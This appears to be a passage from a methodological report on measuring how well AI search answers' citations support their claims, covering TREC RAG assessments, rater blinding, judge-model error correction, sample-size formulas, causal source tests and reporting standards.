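The questions should also be recent, so that a model is less likely to have seen them in training. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly exercise in which research groups test their systems on the same tasks, had people judge AI citations in 2024. The organizers took the questions from Bing search logs shortly before the groups submitted their answers (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*).

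*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, which had 105 questions. Assessors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology judged answers to only 22 of them, choosing the questions they preferred. Letting assessors choose does little harm when ranking systems on the same questions, but it would be a poor way to estimate how often a product fails, because people may prefer topics that are easy to judge.

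The team should save each cited page within minutes of the answer, since a page that changes later can make a good citation look bad. It should save an image of the page as well as the text. Xu and colleagues used software that keeps only the main article, which removes menus and footers but could also remove a table that supports the claim. Some pages will be hard to fetch. Agnoli and colleagues tried up to six methods, from a plain request to an archived copy, and still couldn't read 11.7% of the pages that the overviews cited.

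### Claims and raters

A model can split the answers into claims, but people should check a sample for missing claims as well as faulty ones. Xu and colleagues checked a sample and found that only 24 of the 1,379 extracted claims were faulty, but the extraction had missed at least one fact in 62 of the 100 overviews. If sentences that are hard to split also tend to have weak citations, the measured error rate will be too low.

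Raters need to see the claim, the answer around it and the saved pages it cites. They shouldn't see the name of the system, the other rater's verdict or a model's verdict. Raters who have seen a model's verdicts are no longer an independent check on that model. At TREC 2024, assessors labeled 6,742 pairs of a sentence and its first cited passage as full, partial or no support, and their labels matched GPT-4o's in 56% of cases. For another 4,165 pairs, the assessors could see GPT-4o's label as they worked, and the match rate was 72%. The two sets covered different questions, which may explain some of the difference, but the assessors were probably also influenced by GPT-4o's labels.

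An evaluation needs more than one rater, because even careful people make mistakes. Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 pairs of sentences and passages on which the human assessor and GPT-4o had disagreed. This person agreed with GPT-4o on 51% of the pairs that assessors had labeled without help, and with the assessor on 31%. Some assessors had overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had accepted a sentence that the passage didn't support, perhaps because they already believed it.

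Asking raters to copy the words that support or contradict the claim would reduce both kinds of mistake. The third rater should reach a verdict before seeing the other two raters' verdicts. The team should keep the original verdicts, because agreement before any discussion shows how reliable the final labels are.

After marking a claim as unsupported, raters choose an error class, such as contradiction or overstatement, and grade the error as major or minor. Without the grades, the team can't compare its result with the 8% rate of major errors in medical papers.

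Checking citations by hand takes a lot of reading. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which covers a related TREC task with documents in several languages, describes grouping the sentences by cited document before assigning them to raters. A rater then has to read each document only once.

### Uncited claims and unreachable pages

Suppose 100 claims need a source. The cited pages support 60 and fail to support 15, another 15 claims have no citation, and the pages cited for the last 10 won't open. The support rate is 80% (60 of 75) if evaluators include only the claims they could check, and 60% if they count the other 25 as failures. Reporting all four counts, which readers can't recover from a single percentage, lets them calculate either rate.

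TREC uses two scores to account for uncited sentences. Both give 1 point for full support and half a point for partial support. Weighted precision averages the points over citations. Weighted recall averages them over all sentences, so an uncited sentence scores zero. In 2024, one system scored 70% for weighted precision and 45% for weighted recall. Weighted recall also penalizes sentences that need no source, such as introductions, so a team should set those aside before scoring.

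The team should measure how much of each question the answers cover, as well as their support, because a system can raise its support score by saying less. Of the TREC 2025 entries that assessors graded by hand for both, the one with the best support (84%) covered only 16% of the subtopics in the questions. The entry with the best coverage (70%) scored 36% for support.

### Human-written passages

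If the evaluation includes human-written passages, the same raters measure both the AI error rate and the human baseline. A strict rater then raises both rates, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than a comparison with an old audit. Raters can also count missing citations in both kinds of text, which the audits of medical journals didn't do.

The human-written passages should cover the same subjects as the AI answers and date from before late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The team cuts them to a similar length, gives all the citations the same format and saves the cited works. It also has to decide which human authors make a fair comparison, such as people who write review articles or health websites.

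Raters may still recognize AI text by its style or by the kinds of sources it cites. After they finish rating, the team can ask them to guess the origin of each passage. If they guess right much more often than chance, the blinding has failed and the team should report that.

### Error rates per claim and per answer

The same data can give a low error rate per claim and a high one per answer. If a share p of claims is unsupported and an answer has m claims, the chance that the answer contains at least one unsupported claim is:

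P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^m

In the audit of trending searches, 11% of claims were unsupported and answers had 13 claims each. If errors are independent, the probability that such an answer contains at least one unsupported claim is 1 − 0.89¹³, or about 78%.

The share of answers with at least one wrong citation approaches 100% as answers get longer, even if the system is fairly good. The same happens with human citations. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Detecting Citation Quotation Errors in Biomedical Literature*, Sarol, Schneider and Kilicoglu used a model to check 2,898 citations of 100 highly cited papers, and it found at least one wrong citation for 98 of the papers. Each paper had about 29 citations in the sample, so even a 10% error rate would have affected about 95 of the papers.

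The rate per answer is useful to someone who will act on a whole answer. The rate per claim is better for comparing systems whose answers differ in length. A team should report both, along with the average number of claims per answer.

In practice, 58% of the overviews contained an unsupported claim, below the predicted 78%. Part of the gap arises because some overviews make more claims than others. If half made 5 claims and half made 21, the average would still be 13, but the formula would predict an unsupported claim in 68% of them.

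The rest of the gap arises because errors cluster. For the same total number of errors, fewer answers contain one when the errors are more clustered. If a search finds nothing useful, every claim in the answer may lack support. A misread page can affect several sentences, and some questions are harder than others. The checking process also creates clusters. When a weather page changes before anyone saves it, all the temperatures in an overview fail the check.

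Statisticians measure clustering with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if claims in the same answer are no more alike than claims in different answers, and 1 if all the claims in an answer succeed or fail together. A rough estimate for the trending searches is about 0.13, which would produce the observed 58% if every overview had 13 claims and error rates varied between overviews according to a beta distribution, a common choice for rates. Some of that 0.13 comes from differences in the overviews' length, so 0.1 is a reasonable value for planning a similar study.

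### How many claims to rate

For independent claims, the number needed to estimate a rate p to within a margin e, with 95% confidence, is:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / e²

If the team expects a rate of about 10% and wants a margin of 3 percentage points, it needs 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384 claims. Clustering raises this number, because a second claim from the same answer adds less information than a claim from a new one. The multiplier is called the design effect:

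D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With 13 claims per answer and a correlation (ρ) of 0.1 between claims in the same answer, the design effect (D) is 2.2, so the team needs about 845 claims, from 65 answers. If it rated only 384 claims and ignored the clustering, it would report a margin of error of 3 percentage points when the real margin was about 4.4.

Rating only 5 randomly chosen claims per answer lowers the design effect, D, to 1.4, so about 538 claims from 108 answers are enough. The team has to collect more answers, but the raters judge over a third fewer claims in total. The team also can no longer directly measure how many answers contain an error, because some claims go unrated.

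Comparing two error rates takes a larger sample than estimating one. If the error rate is 10% for AI answers and 15% for human passages, the team needs about 1,500 claims from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly 115 answers and 115 passages, assuming similar length and clustering.

### Correcting a judge model's rate

Two people can each rate 845 claims, but not the 98,020 in the audit of trending searches. For a sample that large, the team needs a judge model, plus human ratings of some of the same claims to measure the model's mistakes. The two measures are sensitivity, the share of supported claims that the model accepts, and specificity, the share of unsupported claims that it rejects.

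The judge's observed support rate includes the supported claims it accepts and the unsupported ones it wrongly accepts:

observed = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate, which gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

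If the judge accepts 50% of claims, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.92, the true share of supported claims is (0.50 + 0.92 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.92 − 1) = 0.42 / 0.72, or about 58%. In a sample of 1,000 claims, that is about 583 supported and 417 unsupported. The judge accepts 80% of the supported claims (about 467) and 8% of the unsupported ones (about 33), which gives the observed total of 500.

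Agnoli and colleagues used this formula in their audit of health questions. Their classifier accepted 51 of the 67 statements that human coders judged supported and rejected 30 of the other 33. The correction raised the support rate from 47.1% to 56.7% but widened the 95% confidence interval from about 2 percentage points to 23, because it relied on only 100 human verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a method for choosing the mix of claims people rate to make the interval as narrow as possible.

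The correction is unreliable when the judge is poor. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when its denominator is small. An error of 2 points in the observed rate moves the result by about 3 points when the denominator is 0.72, but by 13 when it is 0.15.

The same paper discusses another estimator, called PPI++, which starts from the human verdicts:

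true rate ≈ human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all claims − judge's rate in the sample)

The team chooses λ to reduce random error. With λ set to 1, the health audit gives 67% + (47.1% − 54%), or about 60%, which is close to the other estimate given how wide the interval is.

Both formulas are simplest to use when people rate a random sample of claims. Xu and colleagues instead had people check equal numbers of claims for each of the judge's labels. This shows how often each label is right. To get sensitivity and specificity, the team has to weight the results by how common each label is. The accepted claims affect the result most because there are so many of them. If 5% of them were unsupported, the overall rate of unsupported claims would be 15.5% instead of 11.0%.

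### How accurate judge models are

Judge models do much better on benchmark claims than on real citations. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on both in *Detection and Interpretability Analysis of Quotation Errors by Large Language Models*. The benchmark, SciFact, pairs short scientific claims with abstracts. The real citations were 222 drawn from Smith and Cumberledge's audit of general science journals. For each claim, the models chose between support, contradiction and not enough information, and their score was F1 averaged over these three verdicts.

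Models guided only by a prompt scored up to 85% on SciFact but only 29% to 43% on the real citations. The best fine-tuned language model scored 51% on the real citations, slightly below the 53% scored by SciBERT, a much smaller and older model. The language models were especially bad at recognizing citations that misreported the source, with F1 scores below 25%. There were few such citations, so the exact scores are uncertain.

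Before fine-tuning, one small model accepted 87% of the SciFact claims, often because the abstract was on the same topic. For example, it accepted a claim that 90% of sudden infant deaths occur before six months, although the abstract mentioned neither number. More text didn't help Qwen-Plus, which scored 38% on the real citations when given the abstract and ten selected sentences, but 35% when given the whole paper.

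Sarol and colleagues found a similar weakness in work they presented at the Peer Review Congress. Gemini 1.5 Pro was 69% accurate with each of two methods, but it caught only 55 of 220 known errors (25%) when it received the whole cited paper, compared with 113 (51%) when software first selected the five most relevant sentences.

With the better method, the model flagged 34% of the 2,898 citations of highly cited papers. The true error rate may differ, because the model misses about half of the errors and wrongly flags some correct citations. If it flags 20% of the correct ones, which is roughly what 69% accuracy would imply if errors were as common as in the full collection, correcting for both kinds of mistake gives a true error rate of 45%. The estimate rises to 53% if it wrongly flags 15%, and falls to 35% if it wrongly flags 25%. Editors can use a judge this weak to find citations to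 recheck, but not to measure how common errors are.

Those models date from 2024. *How Are Citations Wrong?* tested eight newer ones and found that reasoning before answering raised their F1 scores by an average of 13 points for naming the type of error, but by only 1.4 points for telling correct citations from incorrect ones. These results may not carry over to natural errors in long documents, because researchers had written most of the errors on purpose and the models received the relevant passage.

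The TREC results suggest that judge models are better at ranking systems than at scoring them. In 2024, GPT-4o found no support in 18% of the pairs that assessors labeled without help, compared with 35% for the assessors. Yet the two rankings of the 45 systems were similar, with a Kendall's τ above 0.79, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. In 2025, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B also ranked systems similarly to the assessors but usually gave higher scores. It gave one entry a weighted precision of 68%, where the assessors gave 41%.

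A team that compares systems should measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each one, because a single correction won't work if the judge overrates some systems more than others. This happened at TREC 2025, where the judge gave two entries 82% and 80%, while the assessors gave them 78% and 49%. The assessors covered only 17 questions in this part, so chance may explain some of that gap.

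Mixing human and model verdicts in one score can favor some systems over others. In the RAGTIME task, GPT-5 mini supplied 7,961 of the 25,032 verdicts the organizers needed. If its verdicts were more lenient than the human assessors', systems with more model verdicts had an unfair advantage.

### When the same model cites and judges

If the same model adds citations and judges them, it may misread a page the same way both times. It then marks its own wrong citations as correct, which inflates the score. Using another company's model as the judge should reduce this problem but probably won't eliminate it. On the 537 disputed pairs at TREC 2024, Llama 3.1 405B agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the assessors, which suggests that different models make some of the same mistakes. Rasheed and colleagues describe a similar problem in research agents, where the reviewing agent often has the same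 evidence as the writing agent and so misses earlier errors.

The bias is greatest when the system uses the judge to filter its citations. Suppose a system generates 100 citations, 70 of which support their claims. Its judge accepts 80% of the good ones (56) and 40% of the bad ones (12), and the system deletes the rest. Of the 68 remaining citations, 56 (82%) support their claims. But if the team evaluates the system with the same judge and it gives the same verdicts, the score is 100%. Rogan and Gladen's formula can't correct this score because the judge's sensitivity on the remaining citations is 1 and its specificity is 0, so the formula divides by zero. The team needs human raters or a judge that no part of the system has used.

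### Adding a causal test

None of these ratings can show whether the system used a source. That takes a separate experiment, on a system whose input the team can change. For claims that contain a number or date, the steps are:

1. Ask the question without any sources, to find out whether the model already knows the answer.
2. Supply the sources and record the claim and its citation.
3. Change the number to a plausible alternative everywhere it appears in the sources, and run the system again.
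4. As a control, restore the original text, change an unrelated number in the same passage, and run the system once more.

The control is necessary because an answer can change between runs for no particular reason, or because any edit disturbs the model. The effect of the source is the difference:

effect = P(claim changes | its number changed) − P(claim changes | unrelated number changed)

If 150 of 200 claims change after the relevant edit and 16 change after the unrelated one, the effect is 75% − 8%, or 67 percentage points. The team should report the effect separately for facts the model got right in step 1, because an unchanged claim is hard to interpret for those facts. A planting probe also needs a control, which is the same prompt without the planted words.

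### Comparing the two orders

To compare draft-then-cite with retrieve-then-write, the team runs both with the same model, questions and frozen collection of documents. To also separate the effect of having the sources while writing from the effect of placing the citation markers later, it needs versions that change one of these at a time. The raters receive all the answers in one format and in random order, without knowing which system produced them.

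The main outcome should be the share of claims needing a source that have a citation supporting them. The team should score whether the claims are true separately. If the team scored only the citations present, a system could score well by citing only its safest claims. The team should also record how long raters take to check each claim. Rasheed and colleagues propose this effort as a separate measure, because a correct citation is of little use if checking it takes too long.

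Because both systems answer the same questions, the team can subtract one score from the other for each question and average the differences. This removes much of the variation between easy and hard questions, and it deals with clustering because each question counts once. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference δ, when the differences have a standard deviation s, the number of questions needed is about:

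k = (2.8 × s / δ)²

If s is 20 percentage points and δ is 5, the team needs about 126 questions. The team can estimate s from a small pilot.

A judge model needs separate calibration for retrieve-then-write and draft-then-cite systems, because the two orders may produce different kinds of errors. Suppose 70% of each system's citations support their claims, and the judge accepts 80% of those good citations from each. It accepts 8% of the bad citations from retrieve-then-write but 20% of those from draft-then-cite, because a search for the finished sentence finds pages with very similar wording. The observed support rates are then 58.4% for retrieve-then-write and 62% for draft-then-cite. If the team corrects both with the specificity it measured on retrieve-then-write, it gets 70% and 75%, even though the true rates are equal.

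### What to disclose

Readers can interpret and repeat an evaluation if the report includes:

- The system, model version, settings and dates.
- The source of the questions and the method of choosing them.
- The definitions of a claim and of support, including whether any page cited in the answer could count or only the pages attached to the claim.
- The numbers of supported, unsupported, uncited and uncheckable claims, with major and minor errors separate.
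- The error rates per claim and per answer, the average number of claims, and confidence intervals that allow for clustering.
- The raters' expertise, what they could see, and how often they agreed before settling disputes.
- The judge model, its sensitivity and specificity for each system, and any part it had in writing or citing the answers.
- The origin and date of the human-written passages, and how often raters guessed which they were.
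- The result of the control condition in any causal test.
- The saved answers, pages and verdicts, as far as copyright and privacy allow.
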